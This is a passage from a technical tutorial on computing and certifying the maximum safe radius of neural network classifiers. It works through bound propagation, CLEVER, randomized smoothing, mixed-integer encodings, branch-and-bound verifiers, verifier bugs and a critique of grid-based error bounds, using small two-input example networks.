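Finding K for a deep network is itself hard. One simple method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The product is always a valid constant, but it is often far too large, because it covers the case where every layer magnifies a change as much as possible. A change in the direction that one layer magnifies most may barely affect the next layer's output.

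### Propagating bounds through the network

Bound propagation gets better results by tracking what each unit can output for inputs near α. Suppose the two-input network has a second hidden unit, and the score for B is now

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) + ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁ − 0.1)

Both units output 0 at α, so the margin there is still 0.4. The L∞ radius is also still 0.2. We now ask whether a program can prove that α is robust at ε = 0.15.

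Interval bound propagation computes a range for each quantity in turn. Within L∞ distance 0.15 of α, x₁ is between 0.05 and 0.35, and x₂ is between 0.15 and 0.45. The expression inside each ReLU is then between −0.65 and 0.25, so each unit outputs at most 0.25. The score for B is therefore at most 0.5, and the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this lower bound is negative, the method can't prove that α is robust at 0.15, even though it is.

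The first unit reaches 0.25 only when x₁ is 0.35, and the second only when x₁ is 0.05, so no input brings both to 0.25. The interval bounds are loose because they treat the two units as if they could vary independently.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the units depend on the input. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* introduced one such method, Fast-Lin, and CROWN extended it to other kinds of unit. These methods replace each ReLU with straight lines that lie above or below it over the unit's range. Here only the upper lines matter, because both units raise the score for B. Over the range from −0.65 to 0.25, the best upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve:

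ReLU(s) ≤ (5/18) × (s + 0.65)

Adding the lines for the two units makes x₁ cancel out, which leaves

score for B ≤ (5/18) × (2x₂ + 0.3)

The right-hand side is largest at x₂ = 0.45, where it is 0.333. The margin is therefore at least 0.067, which proves that α is robust at 0.15.

The smallest margin in this region is actually 0.15, so the linear bound still has some slack. At the worst input, (0.35, 0.45), the first unit outputs 0.25 and its line gives exactly that. The second unit outputs 0, but its line gives 0.083, which accounts for the whole difference. Repeating the calculation at other values of ε gives the largest distance that each method can prove safe:

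| Method | Largest L∞ distance proved safe |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 0.067 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant of the margin | 0.133 |
| Interval bound propagation | 0.133 |
| Linear bound propagation | 0.167 |
| True radius | 0.2 |

Slack builds up in deeper networks because a loose range in one layer widens the ranges in the next, and a wider range lets a unit's line lie further from the ReLU. On small digit classifiers, the Fast-Lin paper reported lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact radii.

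Newer versions of CROWN reduce the slack. According to Maleki and Adibi, β-CROWN splits the range of selected units at zero. A ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so a split unit adds no slack of its own. Splitting every uncertain unit would turn the method into a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer but may take exponentially long. SDP-CROWN adds constraints from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation but gives tighter bounds by describing how units vary together.

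Interval bounds, the loosest method, are still useful in training. Melis and colleagues report that training against them consistently works better than training against tighter linear bounds. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and so harder to optimise. How loose a method's bounds are therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the method.

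### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score replaces the proven Lipschitz constant with an estimate. The method draws batches of random points from a ball around the input and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these values to estimate the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller.

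Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. Under gradient masking, a network's gradients give little information about nearby adversarial examples, so attacks fail and the upper bounds they give are too high. Goodfellow argued that gradient masking also makes the CLEVER score too high. If so, the score is unreliable when attacks fail, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

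For example, suppose we change the original two-input network, with one hidden unit, so that it first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. The point (0.35, 0.45) now rounds up to (0.4, 0.5), which has label B, so the L∞ radius at α falls from 0.2 to 0.15. But the scores now change only in jumps, and every slope between the jumps is zero. If CLEVER samples a ball of radius 0.2, it measures only zero slopes and returns 0.2, which is larger than the true radius of 0.15.

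The theory behind CLEVER requires a classifier with a Lipschitz constant, and a discontinuous classifier has none. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), by the group that developed the score, addresses gradient masking by replacing the step that hides the gradient with a smooth substitute when computing slopes. In the example, ignoring the rounding would give a slope of 3 and a score of 0.133, which is below the true radius of 0.15. The method works when the user knows which step hides the gradient.

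Goodfellow's main point still holds because the corrected score is also an estimate. Huang and colleagues list this kind of estimation among methods with statistical guarantees, which they define as guarantees with a quantified error tolerance. But a CLEVER score comes with no stated probability that it exceeds the radius. It may be useful for roughly comparing networks, but it cannot certify an input.

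### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a real guarantee for large networks, but only for the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved an L2 bound for it. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every entry, and a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) gets the winning label, then

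MSR of the smoothed classifier ≥ σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Moving the input by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. The winning label loses the most copies if the original network's boundary is flat and the input moves straight towards it. Even then, the label's share of the copies falls to one half only when r reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

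The two-input network with one hidden unit has such a flat boundary. If σ is 0.25 and inputs may take any value, 85.8% of the noisy copies of α have label A. Φ⁻¹(0.858) is about 1.07, so the certified distance is 0.268, the same as the network's own L2 radius.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. If 858 of 1,000 copies have label A, one can be 99.9% confident that p is above about 0.82, which certifies a distance of 0.23. At that confidence, a sample of 1,000 can certify a distance of at most about 2.46σ, even if every copy has label A. A larger sample would raise this limit, but a small chance of a false certificate always remains.

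We can infer little about the original network from the certificate. If that network also gave label B to a disc of radius 0.001 centred 0.01 from α, its L2 radius would drop to 0.009. But fewer than one noisy copy in 100,000 would land in the disc, so the certified distance would hardly change. The guarantee is useful only to someone who deploys the smoothed classifier, which means running the network on many noisy copies for each decision.

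### Reading a wide gap

A wide gap between the bounds means the radius is still uncertain, and is not itself evidence that the network is fragile or robust. The attack may have missed a closer adversarial example, the proven safe distance may be smaller than it could be, or both may be true. When several methods apply to the same network, input and norm, the best bounds are the smallest distance at which any attack succeeded and the largest distance that any method proved safe.

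Maleki and Adibi's experiment combining two verifiers shows how unfinished proofs can widen a gap. The faster verifier, based on linear programming, certified 14% of the images. The slower one, based on semidefinite programming, should in principle have certified all of those and more, but its solver often failed to finish, which caused part of the gap it left. Combining the two took 72 minutes instead of 156, because the slower verifier only had to run on the images that the faster one could not certify.

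Stronger attacks can also narrow the gap by lowering the upper bound, as they did in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues. If several attacks find nearly the same distance, the lower bound is more likely to be the loose one. This inference is weak if the attacks are similar, and Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are variations on one technique and tend to fail together. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which they acknowledge do not faithfully test networks whose gradients are masked.

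## Computing the exact radius with a solver

Exact methods close the gap between the bounds by ruling out, case by case, every place where a closer adversarial example could be. For ReLU networks, one of the two main methods is to solve the whole minimisation with a general-purpose optimisation solver. The other is to use a verifier, a program that decides whether an input is robust at a given ε, and run it at a series of distances. Both can take exponential time because the decision problem is NP-complete.

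### The radius as a mixed-integer program

A linear program minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and solvers can handle very large ones. A mixed-integer program also has variables that must be whole numbers. Here, each such variable indicates whether a ReLU unit is on (passing its input through) or off (outputting 0).

Take a unit h = ReLU(s) whose input s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and let a be a variable that must be 0 or 1. Four constraints describe the unit exactly:

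- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ s
- h ≤ u × a
- h ≤ s − l × (1 − a)

If a is 0, then h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0, so h is 0, and s can't be positive because h ≥ s. If a is 1, then h ≤ s and h ≥ s, so h equals s, and s can't be negative because h ≥ 0.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use this encoding to compute exact L∞ radii. They take it from a 2017 paper by Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake and describe it as standard. For the two-input network with one hidden unit and the input (0.2, 0.3), s lies between −0.9 and 2.1, and the program is to minimise t subject to:

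- −t ≤ x₁ − 0.2 ≤ t and −t ≤ x₂ − 0.3 ≤ t
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.9
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ 2.1a and h ≤ s + 0.9(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1
- h ≥ 0.4

The constraints on t make it at least as large as the biggest change to any entry, so the smallest possible t is the L∞ distance. The last constraint requires class B to score at least as high as class A.

The single hidden unit gives two cases to check. If a is 0, then h is 0, which contradicts h ≥ 0.4. If a is 1, then h equals s, so 2x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1.3. Since x₁ is at most 0.2 + t and x₂ is at most 0.3 + t, 2x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.7 + 3t, so t must be at least 0.2. The point (0.4, 0.5) achieves this, so the program returns the true radius of 0.2.

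With more classes, the last constraint becomes "class k scores at least as high as the original class". The solver runs once for each rival class k, and the radius is the smallest t it finds. A digit classifier with ten classes therefore needs nine programs per image. For the L1 radius, each entry gets its own tᵢ and the solver minimises their sum, which gives a radius of 0.3 in the example. The L2 radius needs a solver that accepts quadratic objectives.

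To avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones, the solver can first let each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the radius. How useful the bound is depends on the ranges l and u. With the range from −0.9 to 2.1, the linear program returns 0, because a = 0.25 and h = 0.4 satisfy every constraint at the original input.

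But suppose an attack has already found an adversarial example at distance 0.25. The solver can then exclude all points further away, which narrows the range of s to between −0.85 and 0.55. This raises the relaxed minimum to about 0.123, so a good attack can speed up an exact computation.

### Binary search with a verifier

An input that is robust at ε is also robust at every smaller distance, so a binary search can find the radius. The search starts with one distance known to be safe and one known to be unsafe. At each step, the verifier checks whether the input is robust at the midpoint, and the search continues in the half that contains the radius.

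For the two-input network, a radius of 0 is safe and 0.4 is unsafe. Each query halves the interval between them. Its width is about 0.0016 after eight queries and 0.0008 after nine, so narrowing it to within 0.001 takes nine queries. The first query, at 0.2, returns the adversarial example (0.4, 0.5), which lowers the upper bound to 0.2. The next eight, at 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, all prove robustness, so the radius lies between 0.1992 and 0.2.

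A search can need fewer queries when the verifier returns an adversarial example closer than the queried distance. For example, a query at distance 0.3 might return (0.45, 0.45), which is only 0.25 from the input. Elsaleh and colleagues' procedure then sets the upper bound to 0.25.

A timeout gives no information about the radius, so the search must leave both bounds unchanged. Counting it as "robust" would raise the lower bound without a proof, and counting it as "not robust" would reduce the upper bound without an adversarial example. After a timeout at the midpoint, Elsaleh and colleagues try a distance a quarter of the way up the interval, then three quarters of the way up, then distances closer to the ends. If every query between 0.18 and 0.22 timed out, the search could establish only that the radius was roughly in that range.

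Timeouts are most likely near the end of the search, because the remaining distances are close to the radius and leave the verifier little slack. Troxell and colleagues measured this effect on polynomial networks with 100 inputs. They placed each test input 0.02 from a known point on the decision boundary and ran α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branching, for up to 300 seconds per query. It proved robustness for all five inputs at ε = 0.015, four at 0.019, and one at 0.0199. Computing the radius to one more decimal place adds only a few queries, but they can take much longer than the earlier ones.

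### Branch and bound on ReLU states

Most modern verifiers use branch and bound. They first try to prove robustness with bound propagation. If the bounds are too loose, they pick a ReLU unit and split the inputs into those for which it is on and those for which it is off. They compute new bounds for each case and keep splitting until they have proved every case robust or found an adversarial example.

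The version of the two-input network with two hidden units shows why this works. Its score for B is

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) + ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁ − 0.1)

and its L∞ radius is 0.2. At ε = 0.18, linear bound propagation can show only that the score for B is at most 0.453. That is above A's score of 0.4, so the question stays open. Splitting on the first unit settles it:

- If the first unit is off, only the second contributes. Its output is at most 0.34, so A wins.
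- If the first unit is on, then 2x₁ is at least 0.9 − x₂. The input to the second unit is therefore at most 2x₂ − 1. Since x₂ is at most 0.48, this is negative and the second unit is off. The first unit's output is at most 0.34, so A wins again.

The two units have four combinations of states, but the verifier needed only two cases because fixing one unit also fixed the other. This removed the slack that came from treating them as independent. On a large network, splitting on one well-chosen unit may fix many others. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with every unit.

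Troxell and colleagues built networks that exploit this weakness. Their hidden units come in pairs whose inputs add up to a positive constant, so at least one unit in each pair is always on. This makes the network robust by construction. But a verifier that treats the units separately has to split many pairs into cases to rule out both units being off. Whether an exact answer is available can therefore depend on the verifier: of 14 such instances, PyRAT proved all 14 within ten minutes each, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

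### Reusing work between queries

An ordinary binary search starts every query from scratch, although all the queries concern the same network and input. Elsaleh and colleagues avoid some of the repeated work by recording conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states for which the verifier has ruled out adversarial examples.

Suppose a verifier examines the two-unit network at ε = 0.3. When both units are on, the score for B is 2x₂ − 1, which is at most 0.2 because x₂ is at most 0.6. So no adversarial example within 0.3 can have both units on. This conflict also holds at every smaller distance, since a smaller ball contains no new inputs. So at ε = 0.15, a verifier that has assumed the first unit is on can immediately set the second to off.

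Conflicts found at a smaller distance can't be reused at a larger one, because a combination that is harmless within 0.1 may contain an adversarial example within 0.2. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore give each query only the conflicts from earlier queries at larger distances. At each step, a SAT solver checks the stored conflicts and either rejects the current case or works out the states of further units.

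The experiment used 1,000 images of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a target precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The search determined the radius within the time limit for 185 images, up from 160.

This is a useful improvement, but more than four fifths of the images still had no radius at the required precision. The verifier stored an average of 107 conflicts per image, but they rejected a case or fixed a unit's state only about eight times. One likely reason is that Elsaleh and colleagues did not shorten the conflicts. A conflict that lists ten states when three would be enough applies to far fewer cases.

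### Pixel counts and polynomial networks

For L0, the difficult part is choosing which pixels to change. A 28-by-28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, far too many to check one by one. *FocusBranch* therefore branches on sets of pixels. One of its subproblems might cover every change to five pixels in which at least two of them come from a given set. If linear bounds fail to prove that subproblem safe, the program splits it in one of two ways:

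- It can replace the set with several smaller ones. For the set {1, 3, 7, 8}, the smaller sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} are enough, because any two of the four pixels appear together in at least one of them.
- Once the set has only as many pixels as must change, it can add one more pixel, with a separate subproblem for each pixel it could add.

If the program has fixed all five pixels and the bounds still fail, it passes the case to a mixed-integer solver.

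With a limit of 30 minutes per image, *FocusBranch* proved robustness to changes of five pixels for 641 of 740 candidate images, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. The candidates exclude images for which an attack had already found an adversarial example. Some of the gain comes from hardware use, since *FocusBranch*, unlike the earlier verifier, can process many subproblems at once.

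The program checks a fixed number of pixels, but its results can still give an exact radius. For instance, if it proves that there is no adversarial example at four pixels and finds one at five, the radius is exactly five, whereas in L∞ a small interval would remain.

Because polynomial networks have no on-or-off states to branch on, an exact method has to compare all the boundary points where the line to the input is perpendicular to the boundary. A circle generally has two such points, the nearest and the furthest. A typical ellipse has four, although some may have complex coordinates and correspond to no real input.

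Alexandr and colleagues use homotopy continuation to find all the solutions. The method starts with a simple system of equations whose solutions are known, such as x³ − 1 = 0, and gradually changes it into the system they want to solve, tracking each solution along the way. They then discard the complex solutions and take the real one closest to the input. Its distance from the input is the exact L2 radius.

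The method is mainly suited to small problems because there can be so many solutions to follow. For polynomial test networks with 50 or 100 inputs, Troxell and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, instead checked the area around each input with an ordinary numerical search from 50 random starting points. Such a search can miss part of the boundary, so it supports those test cases less strongly than an exact computation would.

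### How large a network the methods can handle

Claims about how large a network verifiers can handle usually concern the yes-or-no question of whether an input is safe within one given distance. Troxell and colleagues write that modern verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. Exact radii are available only for much smaller networks. Troxell and colleagues computed them by mixed-integer programming for networks with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 units each.

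Current verifiers can fail on small networks even when checking a single distance. Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on two sets of problems from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, with a limit of six minutes per problem. The best verifier on each set solved 47 of 90 problems with fully connected digit classifiers and 20 of 30 problems with convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. A different verifier did best on each set.

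The number of units is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In one family of test networks, the first layers map every input in the ball to the same point, so the remaining layers always receive the same values. Four of the verifiers solved all five of these problems in an average of six seconds or less, though the networks had up to 50 further layers. But no verifier solved all 31 problems built from exact radii, whose networks had at most 200 hidden units.

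The number of ReLU units that can be either on or off within the ball matters more, as does the looseness of the initial bounds. Both usually increase as ε grows, so a network may be easy to verify at a tiny ε even when computing the radius is far too hard.

The L0 results are similar. With a limit of one hour per image, *FocusBranch* proved robustness to three-pixel changes for eight of nine candidate images on a network with 34,688 units. On a network with 4,504 units trained on pictures of clothing, it proved robustness for all 68 candidates at three pixels but only 4 of 47 at six.

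### When an exact answer is wrong

An exact method gives the exact radius only if its implementation makes no errors. Troxell and colleagues tested verifiers for such errors using problems with known answers. They computed an input's exact radius, then ran the verifiers at a slightly smaller distance, such as 0.999 times the radius, where the correct answer is always "robust". They also included test networks that are robust by construction, for a total of 225 problems.

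Three of the five verifiers wrongly returned "not robust": Marabou five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. The exact radii they use to check the verifiers also come from a numerical solver, so these can also be inexact. The expected answer at 0.9999 times the radius is reliable only if the solver found the radius to within one part in 10,000.

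Solvers accept solutions that violate constraints within a small tolerance, and this can make the computed radius wrong. In the mixed-integer program above, suppose the user sets the upper limit u to 100,000 instead of 2.1, which is valid but far too loose. Suppose also that the solver accepts any a within 0.00001 of a whole number. It can then set a to 0.000004 and treat the unit as off, while h ≤ u × a still allows h to be 0.4. The solver would report the original input as an adversarial example for itself, at distance 0.

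A limit that is too small causes the opposite error, which is more dangerous because it makes an unsafe network look safe. If u were 0.3, the constraints would prevent h from reaching 0.4, so the solver would report no adversarial example at any distance.

Troxell and colleagues found a bug with that effect in a verifier they do not name. An input is robust only if none of the wrong classes can win, but one part of the program checked the classes in turn and returned only the last result. If an image could be misclassified as a 3 but not as a 9, and 9 was checked last, the program could return "robust". They found the bug by testing distances slightly larger than the exact radius, where the correct answer is "not robust". The developers have since fixed it.

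Comparing verifiers with one another might not have revealed the problem. According to Troxell and colleagues, the VNN-COMP uses a majority vote to settle disagreements caused by numerical tolerances. If every verifier either answers "robust" or times out, the competition treats the input as robust. An incorrect "robust" can therefore go unnoticed if all the other verifiers time out.

Rounding can also make the network behave differently from the formula that a verifier analyses. In exact arithmetic, the original two-input network's scores for A and B tie at (0.4, 0.5), and a tie counts as B. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the label depends on the order of the additions, so two computers running the same network could give the same input different labels. If a computer adds 2x₁ and x₂ before subtracting 0.9, B's score is about 0.39999998, just below A's, and the label is A. If it subtracts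 0.9 from 2x₁ before adding x₂, B's score is about 0.40000004 and the label is B.

### Checking the answer

The answer "not robust" is easy to check because it comes with an input. The user runs that input through the network on the software they will use in practice, confirms that the label changes and measures the distance. This would expose the false adversarial example at distance 0, which still has label A. If an input is so close to the boundary that rounding decides its label, a point slightly further away gives a more reliable upper bound. For example, the point (0.401, 0.501) gives B a score of 0.403 and proves that the radius is at most 0.201.

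A "robust" answer comes with no such input, so checking it requires a proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate, much simpler program can check. Marabou, the verifier that Elsaleh and colleagues extended, can produce these certificates.

For the original two-input network at ε = 0.19, a certificate would cover two cases. If the hidden unit is off, B's score is 0, which is below 0.4. If it is on, an adversarial example needs 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3. But x₁ is at most 0.39 and x₂ is at most 0.49, and adding twice the first limit to the second gives 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.27. The certificate only has to list the cases and the multipliers, 2 and 1. A checker can do the addition with exact fractions, so rounding errors in the solver that found the multipliers don't matter.

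Certificates have two drawbacks. Their length grows with the number of cases, so a proof that took hours to find may also be very large. And a proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding inside the deployed network. One remedy for the second is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. In the two-input network, requiring a margin above 0.001 lowers the largest distance a verifier can prove safe from just under 0.2 to just under 0.1997.

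## Replacing the input space by a finite grid

The solvers and verifiers described so far analyze the inside of a network. Wu and colleagues instead evaluate the network at a finite grid of inputs around the original one. Their two-player games search this grid, so any guarantee from the games depends on how well the grid represents the inputs between its points.

### Searching in steps of τ

Wu and colleagues choose a step τ, greater than 0 and at most 1, and let each entry change only by whole multiples of τ. The grid consists of all inputs that such changes can reach within the search limit d. With τ = 0.1, the grid around the two-input network's original input, α = (0.2, 0.3), includes (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5) but not (0.25, 0.3). If a step would take an entry below 0 or above 1, their search program stops the entry at that bound.

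The finite maximum safe radius (FMSR) is the distance from α to the nearest adversarial example on the grid:

FMSR(τ, k, d, α, c) = min { ‖α − α′‖ₖ : α′ on the grid, N(α′) = c, ‖α − α′‖ₖ ≤ d }

If there is no such grid point, the FMSR is "greater than d". Wu and colleagues write the minimum as three nested choices: a set of features, a set of entries within those features, and the number of steps for each entry. The features together contain every entry and the search may use any of them, so how they divide the input does not affect the FMSR. The nested form matters only because it lets two players split the choices.

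Every grid point is also an ordinary input, so the nearest adversarial example on the grid can't be closer than the nearest one overall:

MSR ≤ FMSR

This holds for any network and any τ. A finite FMSR is therefore an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, as is the distance that a successful attack returns.

In the two-input network, the label changes to B once 2x₁ + x₂ has risen by 0.6. With τ = 0.1, a steps in x₁ and b steps in x₂ change the label if 2a + b is at least 6. In L2, the shortest such change takes two steps in each entry, to (0.4, 0.5), so the FMSR is 0.1 × √8, or about 0.283. The true radius is about 0.268, because the nearest adversarial example is (0.44, 0.42), which is not on the grid. In L1 and L∞, the nearest adversarial examples are grid points, so the FMSR equals the radius.

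A smaller step does not always give a better answer. With τ = 0.12, the point (0.44, 0.42) is two steps away in x₁ and one in x₂, so the coarser grid gives the exact L2 radius. But halving τ never gives a worse answer, because the new grid keeps all the old points.

### The claimed error bound

Wu and colleagues also give a limit on how far the FMSR can exceed the radius. The grid divides the input space into cells with sides of length τ. The centre of a cell is the point furthest from its corners, and it differs from each corner by ½τ in every entry. Its distance from a corner is ½d(k,τ), where

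d(k,τ) = (n × τᵏ)^(1/k)

is the length of the cell's diagonal and n is the number of entries. (This d(k,τ) is a different quantity from the search limit d.) The claimed bound is

FMSR − ½d(k,τ) ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR

| Norm | d(k,τ) | Error bound, 2 entries, τ = 0.1 | Error bound, 784 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ | 0.1 | 392τ |
| L2 | √n × τ | about 0.071 | 14τ |
| L∞ | τ | 0.05 | 0.5τ |

In the L2 example, the FMSR exceeds the radius by about 0.015, well within the bound of 0.071.

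For images, the L1 and L2 bounds are useful only if τ is very small. To limit the L2 error to 0.1 on a 784-pixel image, τ must be at most about 0.007, which is less than two of the 255 steps between brightness levels. The traffic-sign images in Wu's thesis have 48 × 48 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,912 entries, so the L2 bound is about 41.6τ. The error could be as large as 0.16 even if τ is a single brightness step.

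The argument for the bound starts from the nearest adversarial example and rounds each of its entries to the nearest grid value. The rounded point is at most ½d(k,τ) from that example. If it is also adversarial, the FMSR is at most the maximum safe radius plus ½d(k,τ). But the rounded point might have the original label, so the argument needs a condition that excludes this.

Wu and colleagues call a grid point a "misclassification aggregator" if it has a wrong label whenever any input within ½d(k,τ) of it does. In other words, a grid point with the original label must share that label with every input within ½d(k,τ). To ensure this, their theorem requires every grid point α′ within the search limit to satisfy

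d(k,τ) ≤ 2 × g(α′) / K(α′)

Here g(α′) is the margin at α′ of the class that the network assigns there, and K(α′) is that class's Lipschitz constant plus the largest Lipschitz constant of any other class. Dividing both sides by 2 gives g(α′) / K(α′) ≥ ½d(k,τ). The left-hand side is the certified distance from the one-point Lipschitz certificate, so the theorem requires this distance to be at least half a cell diagonal at every grid point.

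### When the condition can hold

Without the condition, the error can exceed ½d(k,τ). Suppose a network has a single input x, its score for class A is always 0.33, and its score for class B is x, with ties going to B. The original input is 0, so its maximum safe radius is 0.33. With τ = 0.1, the grid points at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have label A, and the first with label B is 0.4, so the FMSR is 0.4. The error is 0.07, while ½d(k,τ) is 0.05.

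This does not contradict the theorem, because the condition fails at 0.3. The margin there is 0.03 and the scores approach each other at a rate of 1, so the certified distance is 0.03 instead of the required 0.05. The condition would hold if the class changed at exactly 0.35. The points 0.3 and 0.4 would then both have a certified distance of 0.05, and the error would be 0.05. The condition would fail at 0.3 if the change came slightly earlier, and at 0.4 if it came slightly later.

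The error can also be much larger. If only inputs between 0.33 and 0.37 had label B, the true radius would still be 0.33, but every grid point would have label A, so the FMSR would be "greater than d" for any d.

With more inputs, the condition is even harder to meet. Suppose two neighbouring grid points, p and q, differ by one step in one entry, and the network labels p as A and q as B. The distance between them is τ in L1, L2 and L∞. Let K be the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two classes. The condition then has the following consequences:

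1. At p, the score for A exceeds the score for B by at least ½d(k,τ) × K.
2. At q, the score for B exceeds the score for A by at least ½d(k,τ) × K.
3. Between p and q, A's lead over B therefore falls by at least d(k,τ) × K.
4. The Lipschitz constants allow it to fall by at most τ × K, so d(k,τ) can be at most τ.

In L1, d(k,τ) is nτ, and in L2 it is √n × τ. Both are larger than τ when the input has two or more entries, so if the condition holds, neighbouring grid points must have the same label. Every grid point can be reached from α by single steps within the grid, so they must all have the same label as α. The condition can therefore hold in L1 or L2 only if the grid contains no adversarial example, and then there is no finite FMSR whose error needs a bound.

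In L∞, d(k,τ) equals τ, so neighbours can in principle have different labels. But the scores for A and B must then tie exactly at the midpoint between the neighbours, as they do in the one-input network when the class changes at 0.35, and in a trained network such a tie would occur only by coincidence.

The theorem can show that a region is safe, but it cannot generally bound the error of a finite radius. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this limit, but it follows directly from their definitions.

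In the two-input network, the scores tie at the grid point (0.4, 0.5), so the margin there is zero and the condition fails. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the small L2 error at τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.15 in L∞, the claimed bound is wrong. One step in each entry raises 2x₁ + x₂ by only 0.45, so the nearest adversarial grid point is two steps away and the FMSR is 0.3. The true radius is 0.2, so the error is 0.1, which exceeds the claimed maximum of 0.075.

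### Whether a weaker condition is enough

The proof of the error bound uses only part of the condition, namely that every input within ½d(k,τ) of a grid point with the original label also has that label. Grid points with other labels can be arbitrarily close to the boundary. In the one-input network, this weaker requirement allows the class to change anywhere above 0.35 and up to 0.4, and the error is then less than 0.05.

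In higher dimensions, the weaker requirement also rules out a finite FMSR. If ½d(k,τ) is at least τ, which happens in L1 with two or more entries and in L2 with four or more, a grid point's neighbours must share its label. The original label then spreads from α across the whole grid.

In L∞, and in L2 with two or three entries, some networks with a finite FMSR can meet the weaker requirement. The two-input network does not meet it at τ = 0.1, because the grid point (0.4, 0.4) has label A but (0.45, 0.45), which is 0.05 away in L∞, has label B. A finer grid also fails, because the steps in x₂ always lead to a grid point of class A where 2x₁ + x₂ is at most τ below its value at the boundary. Adding ½τ to both entries raises 2x₁ + x₂ by 1.5τ, which crosses the boundary.

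The weaker requirement also works only for the untargeted radius, although Wu and colleagues state the result for one chosen wrong class. The proof shows that the rounded point has some wrong label, which need not be the chosen one. Suppose a one-input classifier gives label A up to 0.36, label C between 0.36 and 0.38, and label B from 0.38 onwards. With α = 0 and τ = 0.1, the requirement holds and the untargeted FMSR is 0.4, within 0.05 of the true radius of 0.36. But no grid point has label C, so the FMSR for class C is "greater than d", while the true radius for that class is 0.36.

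### The condition in later versions

Wu and colleagues kept the theorem and its condition unchanged in the May 2019 manuscript of their 2020 journal article. Wu's thesis repeats both and describes d(k,τ) as the distance between two neighbouring grid points, but neighbours are only τ apart. Even if they were d(k,τ) apart, two neighbours with different labels could meet the condition only if those labels tied exactly at the midpoint between them.

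Wu and Kwiatkowska, who apply the method to the apparent motion in videos, state the error bound without conditions and then limit the size of the grid cells by the margin at the original input. Their proof uses the same symbol for the original input and the input at a grid point, so they may have meant the limit to apply at every grid point.

Read literally, the condition applies only at the original input, which makes it too weak. In the one-input network whose class changes at 0.33, the margin at the original input is 0.33. The condition would therefore allow any grid step τ up to 0.33, including the step of 0.1, for which the error exceeds the bound.

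### What a grid can prove

The grid can still give a sound lower bound on the radius. If a grid point has the original label, its Lipschitz certificate proves that a ball of inputs around it has that label too. Enough of these balls can cover a larger ball around α, including the inputs between grid points.

Balls of radius ½d(k,τ) around the grid points within distance d of α can miss points near the edge of the ball of radius d, although Wu and colleagues state that they cover all of it. For example, with two input dimensions, the L2 norm and d = τ, the grid consists of α and its four neighbours. A point at distance τ from α along the diagonal is 0.77τ from the nearest grid point, but ½d(k,τ) is only 0.71τ. The corner of the cell that would have covered this point is more than d from α, so it is excluded.

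The smaller ball of radius d − ½d(k,τ) avoids this problem, because each of its points rounds to a grid point within distance d. (If α is not aligned with the ends of the permitted range, the grid also has to include the end values, as the search program does.) So if every grid point within d has the original label and a certified distance of at least ½d(k,τ), then

MSR ≥ d − ½d(k,τ)

The largest d that passes this test gives the best lower bound, and a separate search for the nearest adversarial grid point gives the upper bound. For the two-input network in L2, where the true radius is about 0.268, the results are:

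| Step τ | Lower bound | FMSR (upper bound) | Grid points needed for the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.283 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.269 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.257 | 0.268 | about 2,000 |

At τ = 0.1, the two bounds are 0.13 apart, nearly twice the error of 0.071 that the theorem seems to guarantee. The lower bound is also below the 0.179 certified from α alone, and only the finer grids give a better one.

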